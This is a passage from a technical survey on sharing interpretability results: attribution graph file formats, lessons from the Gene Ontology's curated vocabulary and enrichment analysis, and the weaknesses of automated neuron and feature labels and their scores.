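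The format is therefore a working standard for exchanging and viewing attribution graphs. It is less suitable for archiving them, because a valid file can omit the dictionary and the pruning settings. Neuronpedia could fix this by making a few existing fields required. Neuronpedia accepts uploads only for models that have an entry on the site, but researchers can create new entries.

MIB's format has had fewer users. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits to the competition. CircuitKIT's record mainly connects the toolkit's own modules, and it is too early to judge its wider adoption.

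### What a graph for one prompt can show

An attribution graph can be a good guide to which experiments to try. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. Rankings by the two measures had a correlation of 0.72. When they changed activations in both the local replacement model and the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged in more distant layers. A link between distant layers may therefore need more checking than one between neighbouring layers.

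Some graphs explain very little. The team asked a model for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace where the refusal came from.

By default, a graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. The researchers found them by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph of the Jordan question alone would not have shown these features, because his name had switched them off.

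A single graph also can't establish how a model handles a whole task. The Dallas graph doesn't show whether Gemma uses a "California" step for Oakland, so Hanna and colleagues made a second graph. They say nobody yet knows how to combine graphs for many prompts into one coherent mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to calculate links that apply to every prompt. Many of the strongest links joined features that never activate together, so they had no effect in practice. Weighting the links by how often features activate together made them easier to interpret, but also made some extremely weak links look important. The graph schema requires every file to have a prompt, so it could not properly store such a general circuit even if the method improved.

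## A shared vocabulary: the Gene Ontology

Neuronpedia's graph schema requires a label for every node but accepts any wording, so two teams can give the same feature different names and no program will detect the mismatch. Biologists had a similar problem with genes in the late 1990s. They created the Gene Ontology (GO), which now has about 40,000 defined terms for what genes do and more than a million experimentally supported statements linking genes to those terms. It has become one of the most widely used resources in biology, although researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from it, often by misinterpreting missing records.

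### Why three databases agreed on terms

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses to make a product, usually a protein. By early 2000, biologists had sequenced the genomes of budding yeast, a nematode worm and the fruit fly, and found that very different species share many genes. According to *Gene Ontology* (Ashburner, Ball and colleagues, 2000), about 12% of the worm's roughly 18,000 genes make proteins similar enough to yeast proteins for biologists to infer what the worm proteins do. Biologists could therefore experiment on yeast, which is easy to work with, and in principle use software to copy their findings about a yeast gene to its counterparts in worms, flies and people.

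The databases for different species used different words to describe genes. *Introduction to the Gene Ontology and GO annotation resources* (Huntley, 2012) compares this to calling one vegetable an eggplant, an aubergine or a brinjal. Even the word "function" was ambiguous. Biologists might give the function of tubulin, a protein in the cell's internal scaffolding, as "GTPase", which refers to a chemical activity, or as "constituent of the mitotic spindle", which refers to a structure.

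The teams behind the yeast, fruit fly and mouse databases founded the GO Consortium to agree on a common vocabulary. They gave it three branches, so that nobody had to choose between answers like the two for tubulin:

- Molecular function covers what a gene product does at the molecular level, such as "DNA-binding transcription factor activity".
- Biological process covers the larger task it contributes to, such as "DNA-templated DNA replication".
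- Cellular component covers where in the cell it acts, such as "mitochondrion".

The three branches had about 4,500 terms in April 2000. By July 2025 they had 39,906, nearly two-thirds of them for biological processes, according to the consortium's paper *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025).

### Relations between terms, and one worked gene

Each term has an identifier, a definition and links to other terms. An "is a" link connects a term to a broader one. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Relations in the Gene Ontology* gives the example of glucose transport, which is a monosaccharide transport because glucose is a monosaccharide, or simple sugar. A "part of" link connects a step to a longer process, or a component to a larger structure.

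A term in the Gene Ontology can have several broader terms, so the ontology is a graph rather than a tree. For instance, the original ontology placed DNA ligation, the joining of pieces of DNA, under DNA replication, DNA repair and DNA recombination, because cells need it for all three.

When a curator, a specialist who reads papers and records their findings, annotates a gene to a term, the gene also belongs to every broader term that "is a" and "part of" links lead to. If $D(g)$ is the set of terms that curators have assigned to gene $g$, its full set of terms is

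$$T(g) = D(g) \cup \{a : a \text{ is broader than some } t \in D(g)\}$$

The human gene MAP4K2 is an example of how many terms this rule can add. It makes a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules, which acts near the start of a chain of signals called the JNK cascade. *On the Use of Gene Ontology Annotations to Assess Functional Similarity* (Thomas, Wood and colleagues, 2012) lists the biological process terms that the gene had from experimental evidence in November 2011. Curators had assigned just one, "activation of JUN kinase activity", and another 66 followed from it under the rule.

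Some of these broader terms describe what MAP4K2 regulates, from "regulation of kinase activity" up to "regulation of molecular function". Others describe the signalling it takes part in, such as "JNK cascade", "signal transduction" and "response to stress". A researcher who searches for every gene involved in signal transduction will therefore find MAP4K2, even though no curator linked it to that term directly. But if an editor adds a false "is a" link, the same rule gives every gene below it a false annotation.

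### What an annotation contains

The Gene Ontology Consortium distributes annotations as text files with one annotation per row. Its *GO Annotation File (GAF) 2.2* defines 17 columns, and the most important are shown below. The example's reference, evidence code, date and group are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Gene product | MAP4K2 (human) |
| Relation | involved in |
| Term | GO:0007257, activation of JUN kinase activity |
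| Reference | PubMed number of a published paper |
| Evidence code | IDA, inferred from direct assay |
| Date | 14 March 2005 |
| Assigned by | UniProt, a protein database |

The relation in a GO annotation helps curators avoid overstating a finding. According to the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Introduction to GO annotations*, "involved in" means that the gene product's activity is an integral part of the process. If researchers know that a gene affects a process but not how, curators use "acts upstream of or within" instead. "Located in" means only that someone has detected the product in a place, while "is active in" means that it performs its function there.

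Evidence codes fall into six classes, which the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* describes:

| Class | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | IMP, mutant phenotype | An experiment in the cited paper |
| Phylogenetic | IBA, biological aspect of ancestor | A reviewed model of how functions evolved in a gene family |
| Computational | ISS, sequence or structural similarity | An analysis of sequences or other data, with some input from a curator |
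| Author statement | TAS, traceable author statement | A statement in the cited paper |
| Curator statement | ND, no biological data available | A curator's judgement |
| Automatic | IEA, electronic annotation | Software, with no review of the individual annotation |

Most automatic annotations come from three methods. In the most comprehensive, curators link a term to a sequence pattern that related proteins share, and software assigns the term to every protein that matches. The second method translates UniProt keywords into GO terms, and the third copies experimental annotations between matching genes in related species.

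The codes identify the kind of evidence, but people often misread them as grades of quality. *A Literature Review of Gene Function Prediction by Modeling Gene Ontology* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites a comparison in which automatic annotations of molecular function were much more reliable than those based on untraceable author statements. The codes are also coarse, since "direct assay" can mean many techniques. A separate vocabulary, the Evidence and Conclusion Ontology, has terms for specific methods such as microscopy.

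### Recording that a gene does not do something

Curators can add "NOT" to a relation. They use it only when a reader might expect the gene to have the function and there is good evidence that it doesn't, such as an experiment or the loss of an essential part of the protein. They do not use it just because an experiment failed to detect the function. If published results conflict, a gene can have both a positive and a NOT annotation for the same term.

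A NOT annotation also applies to all narrower terms, unlike a positive annotation, which extends to broader ones. For example, a protein without protein kinase activity cannot have the more specific protein tyrosine kinase activity. The NOT annotation does not extend to broader terms, because the protein could still act on something other than proteins.

Curators also record when they find no evidence of what a gene does, by annotating the gene to the broadest term in the branch and adding the code ND. A gene that no curator has looked at has no annotation, so readers can tell the two cases apart.

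### GO-CAM and causal models

Standard annotations are independent of one another. A database might contain separate statements that two enzymes take part in the JNK cascade, with nothing to show that the first activates the second. GO Causal Activity Models, or GO-CAMs, add these connections.

The basic unit is an activity, which combines a molecular function with the gene product that performs it, the place where it happens and the larger process it belongs to. Curators connect activities with defined causal relations. For example, a model of the JNK cascade might include MAP4K2's kinase activity, with a link showing that it activates the next kinase in the chain. Each element needs evidence, and a single assertion can have several pieces of evidence.

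Aleksander and colleagues count 1,571 of these models in July 2025, nearly five times as many as three years earlier. The 907 models for human genes contain only 1,606 distinct gene products, a small fraction of the human total.

Combining models has already exposed gaps in what biologists know. When PomBase, the fission yeast database, joined its models into one large network, its curators found activities that must occur but that no known protein performs. They also found nonessential genes in the middle of pathways that appear essential, which suggests that the yeast has an alternative route or that the model of the pathway is wrong.

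An attribution graph also links parts by their effects, but its weights come from one prompt and one calculation. A GO-CAM has no such weights, and curators typically assemble it from many separate experiments.

### Enrichment analysis

Many genetics experiments produce a list of genes, such as 100 genes that become more active in infected cells. The names alone mean little to most biologists. Enrichment analysis finds GO terms that apply to genes in the list more often than chance would explain.

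Suppose the experiment measured $N$ genes, of which $K$ belong to a certain term, and the list contains $n$ genes, of which $k$ belong to it. If the list were a random selection, the probability of finding at least $k$ would be

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Each part of the sum is the number of ways to choose exactly $i$ genes from the Gene Ontology term and the rest from elsewhere, divided by the number of possible lists. In a hypothetical experiment with 20,000 genes, 200 belong to "response to virus", so a random list of 100 would contain one of them on average. If the real list contains ten, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 6 in 100 million. Even if the software tests 10,000 terms, chance is very unlikely to produce a result this extreme.

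The calculation depends on the rule about broader terms. Ten genes in the list might have ten different specific annotations, and software that counted each annotation separately would find no pattern. Under the rule, all ten genes also count towards "response to virus", so the software can detect what they have in common.

Ashburner and colleagues gave an early example in 2000, using a group of yeast genes whose activity rose and fell together across about 100 experiments. The genes' names were uninformative, but their GO annotations suggested that they help proteins to fold. Enrichment analysis has since become routine and is the main reason so many biologists depend on GO. *The Gene Ontology resource*, a paper from the consortium, reports that over 100,000 publications had cited GO by December 2020.

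A strong result can still mislead. *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a tuberculosis study by Berry and colleagues. They found a set of genes related to interferon, a signal in the immune response, and proposed some of them as diagnostic markers. Later work showed that such genes are not specific to tuberculosis. Identifying what the genes had in common did not show whether they could distinguish one disease from another.

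### How much of biology GO covers

In July 2025, GO had 1,135,364 experimentally supported annotations from more than 185,000 papers, excluding direct annotations to "protein binding", a very uninformative term. That is about 14% more annotations than in November 2022. Aleksander and colleagues give 12%, which is the increase as a share of the newer total.

Experiments alone provide annotations for 68% of human protein-coding genes. To cover more, the consortium's curators use evolutionary trees. They place the experimental annotations for a family of related genes on the family's tree, decide on which branches a function probably appeared or disappeared, and assign the function to the other genes on those branches. The first complete set for human genes, which the consortium calls the functionome, covered 82% of them, and the second covers 84%. Only 47% have annotations in all three branches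 of the ontology. Coverage is lower for species further from the usual laboratory animals, at 43% on average for plants and 35% for archaea, a group of single-celled organisms.

### What curation costs

Curators have to read the papers, and Karp (2016), in *How much does curation cost?*, calculated what this cost EcoCyc, a database about the bacterium *E. coli*. Over five years, EcoCyc spent $2.1 million on curation and added 9,606 publications, or $219 per publication. Some of the curators worked in Mexico and Australia. If they had all worked at American universities, the figure would have been about $320.

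Karp compares the $219 with a typical research grant of $250,000 a year, which he assumes produces one paper. On that assumption, curation adds less than 0.1% to the cost of the research. Karp has an interest in the answer because he works on EcoCyc, and his estimate leaves out software, websites and quality checks. But it is one of the few estimates published with its method.

GO's curators added experimental annotations from roughly 15,000 papers in the three years to July 2025. At Karp's prices, that work would cost $1.1 million to $1.6 million a year, and curating all 185,000 papers would cost $40 million to $59 million. These rough estimates are in 2016 dollars and exclude the cost of maintaining the terms and revising old annotations.

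Volunteers are unlikely to replace paid curators. In *Crowd-sourcing and author submission as alternatives to professional curation* (2016), Karp reviewed 20 years of experience and concluded that crowd-sourcing had not worked for biological databases. Language models may help more. Aleksander and colleagues describe a test in which an AI system wrote plausible definitions for new terms, but some were subtly wrong and only the more expert curators noticed. The consortium has since deployed an AI agent that researches and drafts terms and checks its changes with validation software. In late 2025, the consortium was still evaluating the agent.

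Much of the money for the founding databases came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), so GO, like NWB, is vulnerable to NIH funding decisions. Oliver and colleagues (2016) objected to a proposal by several NIH institutes to end database funding over four years, which would have saved 0.37% of the biomedical research budget. GO survived, but a 2026 Genes to Genomes post about databases for individual species, *From Arabidopsis to Zea mays, there's a knowledgebase for that*, describes their funding as "unstable and decreasing". These databases supply many of GO's annotations. It is unclear how much funding GO itself has lost, if any, but it published a full data release on 25 March 2026.

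### Conclusions that changed with the release

In January 2015, 57% of the annotations for human genes were automatic, according to Tomczak and colleagues. The data used in *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Protein Functional Similarity within an Orthology-based Framework* (Weichenberger, Palermo and colleagues, 2017) included biological process annotations for 93,806 human protein entries, but for only 21,212 (23%) without the automatic ones. Weichenberger and colleagues note that including automatic annotations usually improves measures of how similar two proteins are, but most of these annotations cannot be traced to an experiment.

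Tomczak and colleagues wanted to know whether changes in GO affected the conclusions that researchers drew from it. They took lists of genes from 104 analyses of disease, based on more than 23,000 human samples, and ran the same enrichment analysis with GO releases from 2004 to 2015. To compare the resulting sets of terms $A$ and $B$, they used the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

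The score is the number of terms in both sets divided by the number in either, so 1 means identical results and 0 means no overlap. The team compared results against those from the March 2015 release. When they changed only the annotations, the median score stayed between 0.04 and 0.1 for every year until 2010. A researcher who repeated a 2010 analysis in 2015 would typically have found an almost entirely different set of terms.

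The results for an influenza gene list changed as GO grew. Biologists have known since 1981 that infected people produce interferon-gamma, so "response to interferon-gamma" should appear in the results. GO had no such term until March 2008. Until 2011, only 15 human genes belonged to it, and just two of those were among the 967 genes in the influenza list. By 2012 the term had 87 genes, and it became significant for the first time.

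The low scores therefore partly reflect progress. The study compared old results with newer ones without testing whether either were correct, and in the influenza case the newer result was better. A researcher in 2010 could have wrongly concluded that influenza caused no interferon response, when the response was missing because of the state of GO at the time.

The annotations are also very unevenly distributed. In 2015, 16% of human protein-coding genes had more than ten annotations each and together accounted for 58% of the total, while about a third of genes had none. These figures exclude automatic annotations and the cellular component branch. Researchers tend to reinforce the imbalance because they choose which genes to study next using enrichment analysis, which favours genes that others have already studied. Heavy annotation can also distort comparisons. PARK2, a gene involved in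 Parkinson's disease, had 91 biological process terms, and by one measure its average similarity to 1,000 random mouse proteins was higher than that of 99.7% of human proteins.

The consortium asks everyone who publishes an analysis to cite the GO release they used, and keeps old releases available so that others can repeat the work. This helps researchers explain why a result changed between releases, but doesn't prevent the change. Blake, a consortium member, warns in *Ten Quick Tips for Using the Gene Ontology* (2013) that some analysis tools contain out-of-date copies of GO and don't report which version they use.

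### A few very large experiments

Schnoes, Ream and colleagues (2013), in *Biases in the Experimental Annotations of Protein Function*, grouped 76,137 papers by the number of proteins each had contributed to GO's experimental annotations. 108 of the papers (0.14%) had contributed at least 100 proteins each, and together these accounted for 25% of the proteins annotated.

The largest studies usually apply one technique to thousands of proteins at once, so they tend to yield one fairly simple finding about each. Most of their terms gave a location in the cell, and only 5% described molecular functions, compared with 22–26% for smaller studies. Their terms were also less specific on average.

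These studies were the only experimental source for 62% of the annotated proteins in fission yeast and 35% in humans, but only 5% in *E. coli*. An "experimental" code might therefore mean a detailed study of one protein or a single row in a table of thousands. GO now gives high-throughput experiments their own codes, so users can exclude those annotations or analyse them separately.

### When a missing annotation looks like a missing function

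The longest dispute about GO concerned the "ortholog conjecture", the assumption that orthologs are more similar in function than paralogs. Orthologs are genes in different species that descend from one gene in their last common ancestor. Paralogs come from a gene that was duplicated, after which one copy can take on a new function. Biologists rely on the conjecture daily, and if it were false, copying findings from mouse genes to their human orthologs would be much riskier.

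In *Testing the Ortholog Conjecture with Comparative Functional Genomic Data from Mammals*, Nehrt, Clark and colleagues (2011) tested the ortholog conjecture on 2,579 pairs of human and mouse orthologs and 21,771 pairs of paralogs. They scored each pair by how many experimentally supported GO terms the two genes shared. Paralogs within one species scored as more similar than orthologs, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts.

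In one of their examples, the human gene MAP4K2 scored 82% against a human paralog, MAP4K3, but only 5% against its mouse ortholog, although the ortholog's sequence is 94% identical. Thomas and colleagues, who belong to the GO Consortium, went back to the experiments and found that researchers had studied both human genes for their part in signalling. For the mouse gene, GO's experimentally supported process annotations covered only the movement of vesicles, small packages inside the cell. Nobody had shown that the mouse gene lacks a signalling role, and there was good reason to think it has one.

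The same bias affects mouse and human annotations in general, because researchers can do experiments on whole mice that they can't do on people. Mouse genes had 22,114 annotations for developmental processes, while human genes had 3,197. Human genes had twice as many annotations as mouse genes for protein binding, which researchers can study in isolated cells. Two genes from the same species therefore tend to share terms even when their functions differ.

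Chen and Zhang (2012), in *The Ortholog Conjecture Is Untestable by the Current Gene Ontology*, followed the same pairs of genes through GO releases from 2006 to 2011. The similarity of orthologs in biological processes rose by 14.8% a year, compared with 5.6% for older paralogs and 1.4% for more recent ones. If these trends continued, orthologs would overtake both groups of paralogs by 2013, so the result depended on when someone did the test.

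They also examined pairs of genes that make identical proteins and appear in the same paper, where differences in function should be rare. All nine pairs of paralogs had identical annotations, but only nine of the 31 pairs of orthologs did, and eight had no annotations in common. None of the papers on those eight reported any difference in function. In some cases, researchers had done different experiments on the two genes. In others, curators had made mistakes, such as annotating a mouse gene based on an experiment in human cells. Some "experimental" annotations for human genes came from work on monkeys, and transferring those results to humans assumes the conjecture that the study was meant to test.

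Calling the conjecture untestable was probably too strong. *Resolving the Ortholog Conjecture* (Altenhoff and colleagues, 2012) compared 13 species using GO and found that orthologs were only modestly more similar in function than paralogs at most levels of sequence similarity. Chen and Zhang tested the conjecture without GO, by measuring how active genes are in different tissues, and also found support for it, at least for gene activity.

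The GO consortium repeatedly states in its documentation that GO follows an "open-world" rule, under which a missing annotation means only that nobody has recorded the function. But the rule is easy to break without noticing, because any score that counts shared terms treats a missing annotation as a difference. Enough NOT annotations would solve the problem, but they remain rare, partly because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a negative result may come from unsuitable experimental conditions and is harder to publish. Thomas and colleagues recommend checking individual genes by hand before trusting a new kind of large-scale analysis.

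### Removing terms

For many years, GO grew as curators requested terms to fit particular experiments. Users now complain that enrichment analysis often returns long lists of nearly identical terms. Since about 2020, the consortium has put more effort into reviewing whole areas of the vocabulary. In the three years to July 2025, it added 768 terms and removed 4,173.

Some of the removed terms described the effects of interfering with a gene rather than its normal role. Others duplicated a term in another branch. For example, "DNA methylation on cytosine" was listed as a process, although it is a single chemical reaction that GO already listed as a molecular function. Curators moved many of the affected genes to a process that the reaction contributes to.

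When the consortium removes a term, curators review the annotations that used it and replace them where they can. They had to check more than 2,000 annotations when the consortium withdrew a group of terms for binding to histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around. The consortium reports that enrichment analysis with the functionome alone gives far fewer terms but still finds the relevant ones. Removing terms and using only the functionome both make results easier to read but harder to compare with older ones.

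## Describing what a feature or neuron does

The Gene Ontology's curators read papers and choose terms by hand. That would be far too slow for interpretability, where one feature dictionary can contain millions of features, so researchers have language models write most of the labels. These labels are quick to produce and often sensible, but the usual tests of them are weaker than they appear. A label that passes may still leave out how the component affects the model's answer.

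### How a language model labels a component

Researchers run a large body of text through the model and save passages that activate the feature or neuron, usually including those that activate it most strongly. They show these to a second language model, the explainer, and ask what the passages have in common. The answer is typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

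Neuronpedia's method from June 2025 also gives the explainer the output tokens that the feature promotes most and the tokens that came right after its strongest activations. It tells the explainer to leave out padding such as "tokens related to the word". For one feature, a 23-word label became "sounds". Lin warns that the method may miss subtle patterns that run through a longer text.

Natural language autoencoders can sometimes label features too. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a feature's direction to the model that turns activations into text, and the resulting description sometimes matched the passages that activate the feature most strongly. They don't know why this works.

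Another language model, the scorer, then tests the label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names two dominant systems. OpenAI's, from 2023, uses a test called simulation. EleutherAI's Delphi cuts the cost by a factor of about 150 by using cheaper tests and open models.

In simulation, the scorer sees only the label and some text, and predicts the component's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

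$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the predicted activation, and bars mark averages over all test tokens. Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 1.2, 0 and 8.5 on the four words "A ranch near Dallas". A scorer given the label "cities in Texas" might predict 0, 0, 0 and 10, for a correlation of 0.99. A scorer given "farms and ranches" might predict 0, 10, 0 and 0, for a correlation of −0.20.

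In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides whether the component is active anywhere in each. Fuzzing is a variant in which software marks some of the tokens, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. A common measure for both is balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of active passages accepted} + \text{share of inactive passages rejected})$$

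In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) describes a typical fuzzing run with 20 active passages and five inactive ones. A scorer that always outputs "yes" would be right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses a different detection score, AUC, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a random active passage above a random inactive one. A record containing only "detection: 0.8" is therefore ambiguous.

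### Current scores and their weaknesses

Two recent projects use AI agents to write more careful descriptions of neurons. In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), agents write a separate description for each of a neuron's meanings and revise each description after seeing its score. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. The table compares both projects' scores with others from 2026.

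| Source | Components | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, with GPT-4's 2023 labels and predictions | Simulation | 0.160 |
| Chen | 49 GPT-2 small features | Simulation on randomly cut passages | 0.331 |
| Liu and colleagues | Neurons in three small open models | Correlation, for each meaning separately | 0.39–0.66 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Features of Pythia-160M, a small open model | Simulation | 0.57–0.71, depending on the text collection |
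| van der Ben and colleagues | The same | Detection (AUC) | 0.66–0.69, depending on the text collection |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Detection against random text | 95% accuracy |

The 95% is impressive, but random text makes the test easier because most random passages are unrelated to the label. Tigges and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they predicted a neuron's strong activations from its description alone. The predictions undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. Using the descriptions, a language model also wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

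A high score does not always show that the scorer used the label. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The active passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation fell on the middle token. That token was almost always marked in active passages and almost never in inactive ones. A rule that answered yes whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the label or the passage, scored 0.979, while the language models that read both scored 0.838.

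Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software's code. If the marks in inactive passages fell at random instead, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models in only about half of the runs. However, a second rule that only counted the marks and ignored their positions scored 0.969. The language models don't seem to have exploited the middle token. They rarely followed it when it pointed to the wrong answer, although each scorer had only 16 such items. The labels may well be good, but this test could not show that they are.

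Simulation has a similar weakness. OpenAI's test files list each neuron's most activating passages first. A rule that predicted activity throughout the first five passages scored 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160.

A useful check is to rerun the test with the labels shuffled between features. On passages cut at random from ordinary text, Chen's scorer got 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels clearly helped on those passages.

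The choice of passages also affects the scores. For simulation on Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found that the random draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the top ten in another. When papers use these scores to compare SAE designs, the differences they find may therefore come mostly from the draw. For a score to be worth sharing, its record would need to include the test passages, any marks and the score for shuffled labels.

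### What a phrase leaves out

Synonyms are the most obvious problem with free text, since a keyword search for "noise" would miss a feature labelled "sounds". They also affect some scores. van der Ben and colleagues reworded labels and measured how much of the variation in scores still reflected stable differences between features. For simulation, the share was 0.86 on Pythia-160M and 0.93 on the larger Apertus-8B, but for fuzzing it was only 0.24 and 0.27, so a change of wording could give a good label a low fuzzing score.

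Labels also differ in breadth. In the Dallas graph, feature 5,943 belongs to a group for capital cities, but Neuronpedia's label for what is probably the same feature is "cities". An older Neuronpedia method described it as a mixture of locations, political words and code. Whether someone counting the model's features for capitals would include this one depends on which label they read. Tests against random text are poor at distinguishing broad labels from narrow ones. If a feature responds only to sonnets, the label "poetry" may score almost as well as "sonnets", because few random passages are poems of any kind.

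The most serious omission from a component's description is often its effect on the output. Most automated labels describe what makes a component active, rather than what it then contributes to the model's answer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 adds "John" when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description does not mention John.

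The description may still be right about the input. Passwords and Gospels have little in common, so someone who looked only at the inputs could conclude that the neuron has two unrelated functions, although it has only one on the output side. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

An output-side description also needs a sign. A neuron with activation $a$ adds

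$$\Delta h = a\,w$$

to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed list of numbers for that neuron. The "John" neuron has its effect when $a$ is negative, so it adds the opposite of $w$. A record that listed the tokens favoured by $w$ itself would point the wrong way.

Some labels seem to describe a feature's output but are based on the text where it activates. Neuronpedia's older method labeled one Gemma feature "citation numbers", and its newer method labeled it "say 8" because "8" followed the strongest activations in the sampled text. The output tokens that the feature directly promotes were unrelated to the number 8. "Say 8" might still be correct, since a feature can act through later layers, but confirming it would require an intervention.

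Researchers can describe a neuron by both what activates it and what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used both to select neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### The Manifestation Unit proposal

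Chouman and colleagues propose replacing the single phrase with a typed record of six fields, which they call a Manifestation Unit. The examples below come from one of the networks they tested, which generates pictures of faces.

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity (E) | A unique name | Dimension 63 |
| Semantics (S) | Concepts from a fixed list, ranked by strength | Wearing lipstick, 0.303 |
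| Relations (R) | Components with related activations | 368 strong correlations |
| Dynamics (D) | Other statistics | Variance of 0.0174 |
| Guidance (G) | How to change the component to get an effect | Adjust dimension 63 and correlated dimensions |
| Attention (T) | Measurements of attention heads, such as how much they copy | Not applicable |

Software fills in every field in each record. Chouman and colleagues used 40 facial attributes to describe the 512 internal dimensions of a face generator. They also made records for the 224 filters of a ten-class image classifier and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small.

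The researchers asked 50 questions for each image network: 20 about a named component, 15 about a concept, 10 about relations and 5 about making a change. Of the top five results, 89.6% were correct for the face generator and 96.8% for the classifier. The conventional search, which combined keywords with similarity of meaning, got 18.0% and 20.4%, respectively. When they wrote the statistics out as prose, precision fell to 3.7% and 2.8%.

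Chouman and colleagues took the correct answers from the records. For "Which dimensions relate to smiling?", the correct answers were all the records with smiling among their top concepts. The test therefore measures whether a search can find what the records contain, and it would give the same score if the records were wrong about the network. Chouman and colleagues reply that the competing searches had the same statistics. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but they also designed the fields around the types of question they asked, which favours a search by field.

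Much of the advantage came from looking up components by name, which any database can do. Without exact matching of names such as "dimension 63", precision fell to 4.8% for the face generator and 26.0% for the classifier. For questions about concepts, Chouman and colleagues report that similarity search alone reached 78.0% for the face generator and 86.7% for the classifier. The face generator figures are inconsistent, because concept questions made up 30% of the total, and 78.0% on those would give at least 23% overall, not 4.8%.

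The GPT-2 test is more convincing because the correct answers came from outside the records. The searches were meant to find seven attention heads that earlier researchers had linked to the indirect object identification task. Each search returned 30 of the model's 144 heads.

| Text used for the search | Share of the seven heads found |
|---|---|
| Semantics and relations | 0.411 |
| The whole record, undivided | 0.339 |
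| None (random heads) | 0.304 |
| The same text in two random groups | 0.20–0.22 |
| All six fields, separately | 0.196 |
| Keyword search | 0.143 |

The proposal's main comparison is between 0.411 and the random groupings. But choosing 30 of the 144 heads at random should find 30/144, or 0.21, of the targets on average, so the random groupings did no better than chance. The random heads in the table did better than 0.21, perhaps because there were few draws. Compared with the undivided record, which is a tougher baseline, the two useful fields gained 0.07, or about half a head per search.

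Only the entity and dynamics fields made retrieval worse. The entity result is unsurprising, because a head's name carries no information about its function. The numbers in the dynamics field distinguished the seven heads from the others in a separate statistical test, but when used as search text, they matched other heads with high values. A field can therefore be worth recording even if it makes text search worse, and software should probably use numbers like these as filters instead.

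In the image classifier, the records also helped with interventions. Chouman and colleagues amplified eight filters for a chosen class by a factor of 30 to 70. This changed the classifier's answer to that class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. The ranking of concepts mattered because a filter can respond to several classes. Filter 81 has a score of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats, so amplifying it to get "cat" can produce "dog" instead. Using only filters whose top class was the target raised the success rate from 58.9% to 76.3%. On GPT-2, choosing heads by any of the record's fields did not yield a significantly greater causal effect than choosing them at random.

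The filter scores also show that a typed field needs an exact definition. The published formula gives a filter the same score for all ten classes, so it can't have produced both 0.92 and 0.31.

### The case for and against a vocabulary of functions

A controlled vocabulary would solve the synonym problem and make explicit how broad each description is, as the Gene Ontology (GO) does for genes. Researchers could also use enrichment analysis to test, for example, whether a circuit for answering trick questions contains more "negation" features than expected by chance. With free-text descriptions, they would first have to decide which of thousands of phrases counted as negation.

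One argument against a fixed vocabulary is that it limits what researchers can find. Chouman and colleagues first described GPT-2's heads with 48 linguistic concepts, such as nouns, subjects and punctuation. Only three of 16 heads with known roles were linked strongly enough to the right function. The team then switched to four concepts about where a head directs its attention, such as the previous token, and recovered 13 of the 16. The second result probably overstates the improvement, because they chose the new list after the first had failed, and one of its concepts, attention to the indirect object, nearly defines some of the heads. Still, researchers held to the first list by a standard would have missed the roles of most of these heads.

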